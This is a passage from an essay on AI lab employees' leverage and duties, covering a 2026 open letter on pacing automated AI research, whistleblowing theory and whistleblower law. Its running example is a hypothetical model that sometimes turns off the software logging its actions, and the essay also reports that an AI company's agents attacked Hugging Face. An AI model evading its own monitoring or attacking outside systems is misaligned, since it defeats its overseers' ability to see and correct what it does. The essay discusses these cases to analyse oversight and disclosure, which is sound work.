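| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | "Glad to see broad agreement" |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Hoped to contribute to work led by the government |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of DeepMind | No immediate reply |
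| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Declined to comment |

The Anthropic signatories equalled about a tenth of the company's headcount when it listed its shares that autumn. They included the chief executive, so this was hardly a staff revolt against the leadership.

The signatories asked Washington to support tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They also didn't ask their employers to do anything in particular. Companies could endorse the letter without giving anything up, and OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

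The signatories' comments also differ widely. One Anthropic employee wrote that the pace was not yet dangerous, while a colleague called the industry's goal "insane and suicidal". An OpenAI employee wanted America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. A Google researcher signed even though he thought pacing could do more harm than good, because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. They agreed that the option should exist, but not on whether to use it.

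Some slowing followed the letter. Altman committed in September to pacing development alongside rivals, OpenAI shelved a planned release, and Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. But OpenAI had a more direct reason to slow down than the letter. A week before the letter appeared, the company had revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Altman said the breach had forced it to pause its own training, according to Axios. Amodei had also signed the letter, so Anthropic's later delay may only reflect a view he already held.

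It is more doubtful that the letter influenced the government. In September, an article carried by NDTV found little sign that the Trump administration wanted to slow AI development. Anthropic's conduct was also mixed. Less than three months after welcoming the letter, it was circulating the draft bill that would have let officials block a model only under narrow conditions. Supporting both wasn't strictly inconsistent, since the letter concerned an international effort and the bill concerned American courts. But employees who had signed because they hoped for stronger public control over the pace of AI had reason to be disappointed.

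At least one signatory, Jacob Coxon, soon went further and resigned from Anthropic.

### A contract, a policy and a race

Employees are most likely to succeed when they try to change a single contract, because the leadership can give way without anyone else's agreement, loses only the income from that deal, and can be seen to keep or break its word. OpenAI's staff made a similar demand in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back.

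A company-wide policy is harder to win because it also rules out contracts that nobody has offered yet, and it is harder to keep. Google's pledge on weapons lasted nearly seven years, and the protests that led to it were long over when the leadership withdrew it. Employees can still hold the company to a written policy, and people can see when the company backs away from it. Because the old wording had been public, Turner could show that Hassabis was wrong to say the principles "haven't changed".

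The race between companies is the hardest thing for employees to influence because no company can end it alone. If employees persuade one lab to stop, the others can carry on, and the lab that stopped may lose researchers and customers to them. If staff at each of four labs had, hypothetically, an independent 50% chance of persuading their lab to pause, the chance of all four pausing would be only about 6%, and that pause still wouldn't include developers in China.

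A lab that refuses to pause alone may agree to if it knows the others will, which is why so many signatories wanted international coordination. One of them, a senior engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone at the labs in America and China sees that the rest also want to slow down. Employees can help by signing a public list, which shows people at each company what their counterparts think.

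But people who know what a rival lab's employees think still don't know what its executives will do. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter on limits to military AI. They argued that the government's pressure worked only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway. To slow a race, labs would also need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down, which employees can't create by signing letters.

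The race also divides employees in a way that Maven did not. Most of the people who protested against Maven were asking Google to give up work that somebody else did. For employees at AI labs, slowing the race would mean slowing their own projects and perhaps lowering the value of their shares. Some of them like the work and think it will do enormous good.

Leaving can even speed up the race. A researcher who quits one lab over safety and joins another takes her skills with her. The Brookings author praises employees who leave to found companies with different values, and his leading example is Anthropic. Its founders have probably affected the industry more than any petition has, but they did so by adding another competitor. Zarkesh, who worked there, came to believe that the company had sped up the race.

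### Research done by AI

The Brookings author predicted that the power of AI researchers would grow along with the technology. But his argument depends on researchers being scarce, and labs are now using AI to do more of the work researchers do.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second. A company about to sell shares also gains if investors believe its research will soon need fewer people.

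Staff describe the same trend. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first main stage of training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature on "Pacing the Frontier" that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions. They are in a good position to know, but their experience may not be typical even of their own company.

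The share of code that Claude writes is fairly weak evidence of whether Anthropic could manage without its engineers, because someone still has to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that people still set its research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

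In an independent check, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is evidence that researchers were still necessary in mid-2026, but two papers are a small sample and labs have since released stronger models, so it doesn't show how long researchers will remain necessary.

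Automation will probably reduce some employees' leverage well before others'. If an engineer refuses to write some software, her manager can increasingly give the job to an AI agent. A researcher who can tell that an impressive result is wrong may become harder to replace, at least for a while, because she now supervises work that once took a whole team. This would shift leverage further from the hundreds of employees who sign petitions to Turner's few stars.

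It is hard to say whether automation has already begun to weaken employees' influence. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was shrinking the workforce across the industry, which made it harder to repeat the success against Maven. But ordinary layoffs and pressure from the Pentagon could explain the employees' defeat in 2026 on their own. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, very few people may be left whose resignation could delay a new model, and most of them are likely to be close to the leadership.

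## Whether knowledge and influence create a duty

Premise 4 of the argument for employees is that anyone who can see and affect a grave harm has a duty to act. If automation leaves only a few people whose resignation could delay a new model, those few will be unusually able to prevent harm.

Business ethicists have made nearly the same claim about companies. In the late 1970s the drug company Merck learned that a medicine it was developing for livestock might treat river blindness, a disease whose sufferers were mostly too poor to pay. Merck developed the drug anyway and gave it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* sets out the general argument that anyone with the knowledge and resources to relieve a serious problem has a responsibility to do so, unless they would have to give up too much. Most people agree that somebody should help in such cases, but they disagree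 about who should do it and how much the helper must give up. Lab employees also face difficulties that Merck did not, because they may be unsure whether the problem is real and may have promised to keep quiet about it.

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, works on making a lab's models cheaper to run. In a shared folder she finds another team's test report, which shows that a new model sometimes turned off the software that was supposed to record its actions. She can't tell how often this happened or whether anyone has fixed it, and the lab plans to release the model in three weeks. She has no proof that it will harm anybody. What she owes the public depends on where her duty is supposed to come from.

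### Preventing serious harm

The philosopher Richard De George wrote about this problem in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He separated the cases in which an employee *may* go public from those in which she *must*. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his test. Employees may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
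2. they have told their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They are obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. they have strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

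Ruth meets none of these conditions yet, so De George would not even permit her to call a newspaper. Under his conditions, she should start with her manager. If the harm was serious enough, and she took the matter all the way to the board and was ignored, she would be free to go public. She still wouldn't have a duty to, because a report without numbers is unlikely to convince an impartial observer.

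De George's fifth condition originally required strong evidence that speaking out would succeed, which hardly any lab employee could have. Google's staff had no such evidence when they protested Project Maven in 2018, but their protest got the company out of the project. By 1990 De George required only a reasonable chance of success, according to *The De George Criteria*, a guide for computing courses.

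De George set a high bar for a duty to act partly because he distrusted the idea of the engineer as a moral hero. He thought engineers had an important role in large companies but were not usually responsible for deciding how much risk was acceptable. Ruth might learn exactly how often the model evades its records and still have no special right to decide how often the public should tolerate it.

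### Avoiding complicity

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought this theory didn't fit the people it was meant to describe. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly argued that cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. His managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He later told a presidential commission what he had known.

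By then Boisjoly could not save the crew, so a theory based on preventing that harm cannot easily explain why he ought to have testified. Davis found two similar problems. Whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out, although the standard theory requires them to act only when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, and many of them expose wrongs that do no harm of the kind De George had in mind.

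Davis argues instead that employees must speak to avoid *complicity*, which means helping to do wrong. Kenyon lists Davis's conditions in *Repercussions and responsibility*. An employee must belong to the organisation voluntarily and must have learned of the wrongdoing through her part in it. She must believe that the organisation is acting wrongly, and that her own involvement will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows. These beliefs must be justified and true. Ruth can check whether her beliefs are justified, but she may not learn whether they are true until after she has had to decide.

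For Davis, whether Ruth has a duty to warn depends largely on what she works on. If she is making this model cheaper to run, she is helping the lab spread it. If she works only on an older model, she contributes little or nothing to the release, even if she knows just as much. The best witness may therefore have no duty to warn, while someone who knows less has one. The theory also covers only current employees, so a researcher could apparently end her duty to warn by resigning, which seems wrong.

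Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the older view, arguing that Davis misunderstood it and misread famous cases, including Challenger. He also points out that governments and the public protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. Complicity doesn't explain this protection very well, since the public presumably cares more about stopping the harm than about whether an employee is complicit in it. But it does explain why someone who built a dangerous model seems to have a stronger duty than someone who merely heard about it. William Saunders's comparison with the Manhattan Project relies on the same idea.

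### Sharing responsibility

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asks what people who buy clothes owe the workers who sew them in dangerous factories. No single shopper causes the conditions, and most shoppers have done nothing blameworthy, but all of them take part in a process that keeps the factories as they are. Young concludes that they share a responsibility to work with others to change that process.

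Nobody can work on every injustice, so Young suggests four things to consider when deciding what to do:

- *Power*: how much influence the person has over the process.
- *Privilege*: how much she benefits from it, and so how easily she could afford to change it.
- *Interest*: how much she stands to gain from a change. Victims can therefore share the responsibility too.
- *Collective ability*: whether she already belongs to a group that can act together.

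Ruth has little power alone, but more than an outsider, because she can ask the other team what happened. If her shares have made her rich, she can risk annoying her manager. Like everyone else, she has an interest in keeping dangerous models off the market. Lab employees have also shown they can organise quickly, most recently with "Pacing the Frontier". Under Young's approach, Ruth and her colleagues should press for an answer together.

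Young wrote about injustices that last for years, so her account suits the race between labs better than it suits one test report. It also sets no minimum for how much a person must do. A director who signed a petition and then went back to work could say he had done his share, and Young's four considerations wouldn't show that he was wrong.

Kenyon makes a related proposal that the duty to blow the whistle should grow with an employee's privilege, because privileged people usually suffer less for speaking up. At a lab, a famous scientist would then have a stronger duty than a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job. That seems fair, as long as the scientist knows something worth reporting.

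### Professional codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, tells its members to put the public good first. Its 2018 code obliges them to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". ACM adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing, but warns that careless reports can also cause harm, so members should examine the situation first. Ruth has no proof, but she certainly has a sign of risk, so she meets this threshold for reporting, which is much lower than De George's.

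The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) likewise tells engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. If overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. NSPE's ethics board is less strict about other complaints. In its case *Whistleblowing*, an engineer at a defence company objected to unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money. The board held that he had a right to pursue the matter as his conscience directed, but no duty to do so. Under this approach, Ruth would need to find out whether the model's behaviour could endanger people.

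Scientists have a similar norm. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* quotes 1995 advice from the US National Academy of Sciences that anyone who has witnessed misconduct has "an unmistakable obligation to act". A colleague who hid a model's misbehavior in a test from the people deciding on its release might be guilty of scientific misconduct, although the misbehavior itself isn't.

Most AI researchers have no engineering licence, and many never join ACM, so it is unclear why these codes should bind them. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a defence of De George, argues that any employee in an engineer's position has the same duty to protect the public as the engineer. If that is right, the duty does not come from the codes, and researchers in that position have it whether or not they join a professional society.

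*Whistle-blowing and morality*, an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, criticizes textbooks for telling engineers that whistleblowing is mandatory and then praising the people who do it as heroes. An act can be both mandatory and heroic, as when a firefighter enters a burning house. But a firefighter has training, equipment and a crew who expect her to go in, while an engineer at a lab has usually signed an agreement to keep quiet.

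### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | What Ruth should do now | When she would have to go public |
|---|---|---|
| De George | Tell her superiors | When the harm is serious, the company's channels have failed, her documents are convincing and publicity has a good chance of working |
| Davis | Find out whether her own work contributes to a wrong | When it does, and will go on doing so unless she speaks |
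| Young | Press for an answer with colleagues | At no fixed point, though more is due from people with power, privilege and allies |
| ACM and NSPE | Report the sign of risk | Possibly when leaders fail to act on a danger to the public |

None of these views requires her to go public today, but they could disagree if she learns more. Suppose she confirms that the model turns off its records in one run out of ten, and the lab releases it anyway without telling customers. If her work went into that model and she rightly judges the release seriously wrong, Davis would require her to speak even if speaking would change nothing. De George would not, because he requires a reasonable chance of success. If her work had nothing to do with the model, but she had convincing documents and a regulator ready to act on them, De George could require her to speak and Davis would not.

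I think De George's question matters more to the public, because an outsider who might be harmed has little reason to care which team the witness worked on. But Davis is right that some people owe an explanation even when it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Loyalty and confidentiality

The usual objection is that employees owe their company loyalty. Some business ethicists accept this, while others reply that a job is only an exchange of labour for money, and that this is not enough to create such a duty.

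Boot's *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (2019) gives stronger reasons to think that leaking classified government documents needs a justification. A leaker often breaks a promise and may put people in danger. She also takes a greater say than other citizens by overruling elected officials about what should stay secret.

That concern about democracy has less force at a lab, because the public never elected the executives who decide what to keep confidential. It regains force if Ruth publishes something whose secrecy also protects the public, such as a working method for defeating the model's safeguards. Her promise still counts for something, but she and the company cannot agree between themselves to leave in danger the people the model might hurt, who were not party to the promise. It does require her to disclose no more than she needs to, and only when quieter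 methods have failed. Boot attaches similar conditions to leaking state secrets.

None of this is an objection to Ruth telling her manager. The historian Edwin Layton, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, hoped that engineers could become a "loyal opposition" inside American business, and a company about to release a faulty product is better off knowing. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola go further and treat reporting as part of an employee's job. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing 2023) summarises their view that the roles in an organisation depend on each other, so when one person fails, the others have to help correct the failure. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open. If Ruth's lab buried her report, she couldn't work out what to do next from her job description.

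### "Someone else would do my job"

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm. A lab employee can likewise reason that the lab would build its models on schedule without her, and that her replacement might care less about safety.

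This is a serious argument about whether to do the work. If the lab can replace Ruth within a month, her refusal to make the model cheaper will hardly delay the lab. Davis could reply that Ruth would at least not be helping. Somebody who drives a getaway car is an accomplice even if the robbers had another driver waiting.

The argument is much weaker as an excuse for silence. The lab may easily find another engineer to do Ruth's work, but that engineer won't have read the report in the folder, so Ruth may be very hard to replace as a witness. And if she keeps her job because a successor would care less about safety, she has to act on that concern, which includes asking about the report. Similarly, George couldn't justify taking the weapons job if he then worked exactly as his rival would have.

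### The problem of many hands

Ruth may also think that the report is somebody else's responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

The same thing could easily happen at Ruth's lab. The testers wrote down what they saw and assumed the monitoring team would fix it. The monitoring team thought the fault was too rare to matter. The manager in charge of the release read a one-page summary that didn't mention the fault, and Ruth only happened to open the folder. Each of them could truthfully say they didn't decide to release a faulty model. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

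Thompson thought individuals should answer for what they contributed, allowing for ignorance and pressure. He didn't want to blame only the person at the top, who may not have known, or to blame everyone equally, which lets each person off lightly. On his view, Ruth is responsible for what she does with the report now that she has read it, but not for the release.

Experiments suggest that people find this hard to remember in a group. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join an intercom discussion in which one participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. A worrying report in a folder that 400 people can open may therefore be less likely to reach the right person than one that only Ruth has seen.

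It would be tiresome if all 400 of them complained, but most could check in a few minutes whether anyone had logged the problem and whose job it was to fix it. Somebody would then notice if it hadn't been logged or if fixing it was nobody's job.

### Uncertainty about the harm

Ruth doesn't know that the model is dangerous, and a false alarm can do harm. How sure she needs to be depends on what she is thinking of doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a justified warning prevents 100 units of harm. If a mistaken question to the testers does one unit of harm by wasting their time, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. If a mistaken newspaper story does 50 units of harm, by embarrassing the innocent and making people ignore the next warning, she should go public only if that chance is above one-third.

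De George asks for evidence that would convince an impartial observer. That is sensible when it is safe to wait for the evidence, but less sensible when an accident might be what provides it. Boisjoly complained that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe to launch, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. He couldn't prove it because nobody had enough data on how the seals behaved in such cold. A lab that releases models unless somebody proves them dangerous puts its researchers in the same position.

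I think this is a good reason to relax De George's fourth condition when the possible harm is very large and the disclosure is limited. Ruth could reasonably take an unexplained result to a regulator who can investigate it privately, but that result wouldn't justify announcing publicly that the lab has built something lethal.

### The unilateralist's curse

A large group of employees can disclose too much even if each of them is careful. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. All of the scientists may have meant well, but when any one of them can act alone, the outcome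 depends on whoever is keenest to act, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

Suppose that disclosing a lab's secret would be a mistake, and that each of 100 employees has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is necessary. The chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one of them discloses the secret is about 87%. If ten employees had to reach the same wrong conclusion before any of them acted, the chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

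Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. They can talk it over first, or defer to a procedure that the group would accept. If they can't talk, each can ask why nobody else has acted. For example, if 99 equally informed colleagues have read the report that alarmed Ruth and none has acted, that is some evidence that she is wrong.

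These figures hold only if the employees make their mistakes independently, and colleagues who read the same reports and talk to each other don't. In the extreme case, all 100 rely on one report that has a 2% chance of misleading every one of them. The chance of at least one mistaken disclosure then falls from 87% to 2%. But the chance that ten people agree on the mistake is also 2%, nearly 600 times higher than when they judge independently.

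### Silence when a warning is needed

Ruth's 99 colleagues may also have said nothing because they were afraid. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* quotes Mayer, who studied why employees do and don't report misconduct. He says people stay silent mainly because they feel that speaking up would be futile and because they fear punishment from their boss or colleagues. They have reason to be afraid. When Tyler Shultz exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, its lawyers pursued him and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars.

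Now suppose the danger is real and the public ought to know, but because of fear, each of the 100 employees independently has only a 5% chance of being willing to speak. At least one would be willing in more than 99% of cases, but at least ten would be willing in only about 3%. Requiring ten, which prevented almost every mistaken disclosure, would therefore also prevent about 97% of the justified ones.

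The solution is to make employees less afraid to speak up while still requiring them to agree. If each employee's chance of speaking up about a real danger rose to 20%, at least ten would speak up more than 99% of the time. Even if each employee's chance of raising a false alarm also doubled, from 2% to 4%, ten would agree on a false alarm less than 1% of the time. A lab that worries about reckless leaks therefore has a selfish reason to protect staff who raise concerns, because those staff can then find out whether colleagues agree before anyone acts alone.

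Fear also limits what anyone can demand of employees. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is beyond the call of duty, since some whistleblowers are demoted, fired or imprisoned. A disclosure that could ruin Ruth may well be beyond it. It is hard to say the same of something less risky, such as sending an email to ask whether somebody has fixed the logging.

### What employees owe at least

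Ruth should at least find out more. She can ask the testers how often the model turned off its records, in what conditions, and who is dealing with it. All four accounts support this, and none of the objections has much force against it, because asking breaks no confidence, needs no certainty, and does little damage if she is mistaken. Nor can she rely on anyone else to ask. She should stay within the access she already has, since a duty to inquire doesn't entitle her to search her colleagues' private files.

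If the answers don't settle her worry, she should raise it with people who can act on it, preferably in writing, and take it to someone above her manager if he does nothing. She must also be willing to hear that she is wrong. If the testers show her that the fault appeared only in a version of the model the lab has since deleted, she has done her duty.

A duty to tell someone outside the company requires much more. The possible harm should be grave, and Ruth should have evidence that another person could check. The internal channels should have failed, or be too slow or too compromised to use. She should have tested her view on informed colleagues where she safely can, and someone outside should be able to do something about the problem. The duty is stronger if her own work contributes to the danger or if few others know of it, and weaker if speaking would wreck her life. A regulator or another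 body that can check the claim in confidence should usually hear it before the press does. Whether she should also resign and how far the law would protect her are separate questions.

Premise 4 is therefore true in a weaker form than the argument for employees needs. Ruth can owe the public a warning about a model without having an opinion on whether her chief executive is greedy or whether the company should exist. She needs to know about the test and how people responded when she reported it. If they ignored her, that is also evidence about the leadership, and she can share it without claiming the right to judge them.

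## Objecting, organising, disclosing or leaving

Suppose Ruth asks about the fault, reports it to her manager, and nothing happens. She could press harder inside the lab, join with colleagues, tell someone outside, or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called *voice*. *Loyalty* is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first.

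Hirschman noticed that leaving ("exit") can weaken objection from within ("voice"), because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. But managers also listen more carefully to people who could leave. An employee may therefore have the most influence while she can credibly threaten to leave but hasn't yet done so.

Some organisations do harm that nobody can escape by leaving. A researcher who quits a lab because its models might kill people still faces that risk after leaving. Hirschman thought people in this position would often stay to prevent something worse, and that this reason would seem more convincing as the organisation deteriorated. Such reasoning can keep someone in the job indefinitely. Hirschman had in mind American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's government.

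### Objecting inside the lab

Employees usually sacrifice the least by objecting internally. Wiblin argues that this can also work because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and executives fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys. He urged Anthropic employees to tell the company's policy team that its draft federal bill was a mistake. Anthropic promised changes within days, but the draft had already leaked, so it's hard to know how much the staff contributed.

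Managers can also tolerate an objector without listening to her. Hirschman says Johnson's administration gave its doubters the role of official dissenters. They could speak freely, which eased their consciences, but everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. A lab's safety team could end up in the same role. An objection is harder to ignore if it asks for something specific, such as a second test before launch, because colleagues can then see whether the lab did it.

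Current employees also say less in public than former ones. When the research group Palisade released interviews with lab staff about the risk of human extinction, most of the speakers had already left their labs. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, some people resign partly so that they can talk, and the labs lose employees they could have kept by letting them speak.

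### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, people who left OpenAI were not free to talk either. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk.

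Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

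According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company backed down in the face of media coverage; the law had little to do with it. For that to happen, Kokotajlo had to risk the money and a journalist had to obtain the documents. Altman said in defence that OpenAI never used the clause, but part of the harm is that the threat alone can silence people.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same practice. According to a 2024 company statement reproduced in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, it included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some foreign employment contracts. Anthropic said that staff had never risked their earned shares by criticising it, that it was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

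### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help to the signatories of the Right to Warn letter in 2024. Legislators have since filled part of that gap.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or covered colleagues who can investigate |
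| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to AI | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or superiors in the company |

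SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Anthropic copied in its draft bill. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

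SB 53 probably doesn't cover Ruth, because her job is to make models cheaper to run. If she told the attorney general that a model was switching off its records, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. But releasing such a model may not break the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed who could claim SB 53's protection. The title is too harsh, since the people who run a lab's dangerous-capability tests did gain protection. But the Hugging Face attack showed that people with other jobs can also come across important evidence.

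The European rules cover far more people. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employees can report to an authority without telling the company first. They can go public if the authority takes no suitable action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove it had another reason. However, the directive covers only breaches of law, so it doesn't cover dangers that the AI Act doesn't address. It also works through the national laws of member states, which are unlikely to stop a company in San Francisco from firing a researcher there.

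The American bill would help Ruth most. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of that Congress and have promised to investigate AI companies.

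Older federal laws protect some disclosures. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed in November. An employee who knows that a safety claim in the prospectus is false may therefore be better protected than one who knows that a model is dangerous.

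An employee with legal protection can still be easy to identify, and moral and practical advice conflict on whether to complain internally first. De George thought employees should exhaust the company's own channels before going outside. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, called it a classic mistake to complain internally and then blow the whistle, because the company can easily connect the two. It also warned that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over it will probably read it many times. Ruth can reduce this conflict by talking to a lawyer before she complains to anyone. The nonprofit Psst gives concerned tech workers this kind of legal advice.

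### OpenAI fires Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worried that new designs might make models more capable while the models wrote down less of their reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account.

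That summer, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

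On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called people into meetings, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three researchers.

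OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

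The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

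In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given Wang this access for recruiting and that the company's IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so outsiders have no public explanation of why OpenAI fired Wang in particular.

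Both sides agree that there was an investigation, that Korbak used Signal and that some of the messages were automatically deleted. They disagree about whether any of the three broke a rule. The researchers say the company was making up its rules for outside investigators as it went along. All three deny sharing confidential information, Greenblatt denies being the source of The Information's story, and nobody has publicly shown who was. The deletions hurt both sides, because the messages may have contained the evidence that would prove or disprove a leak.

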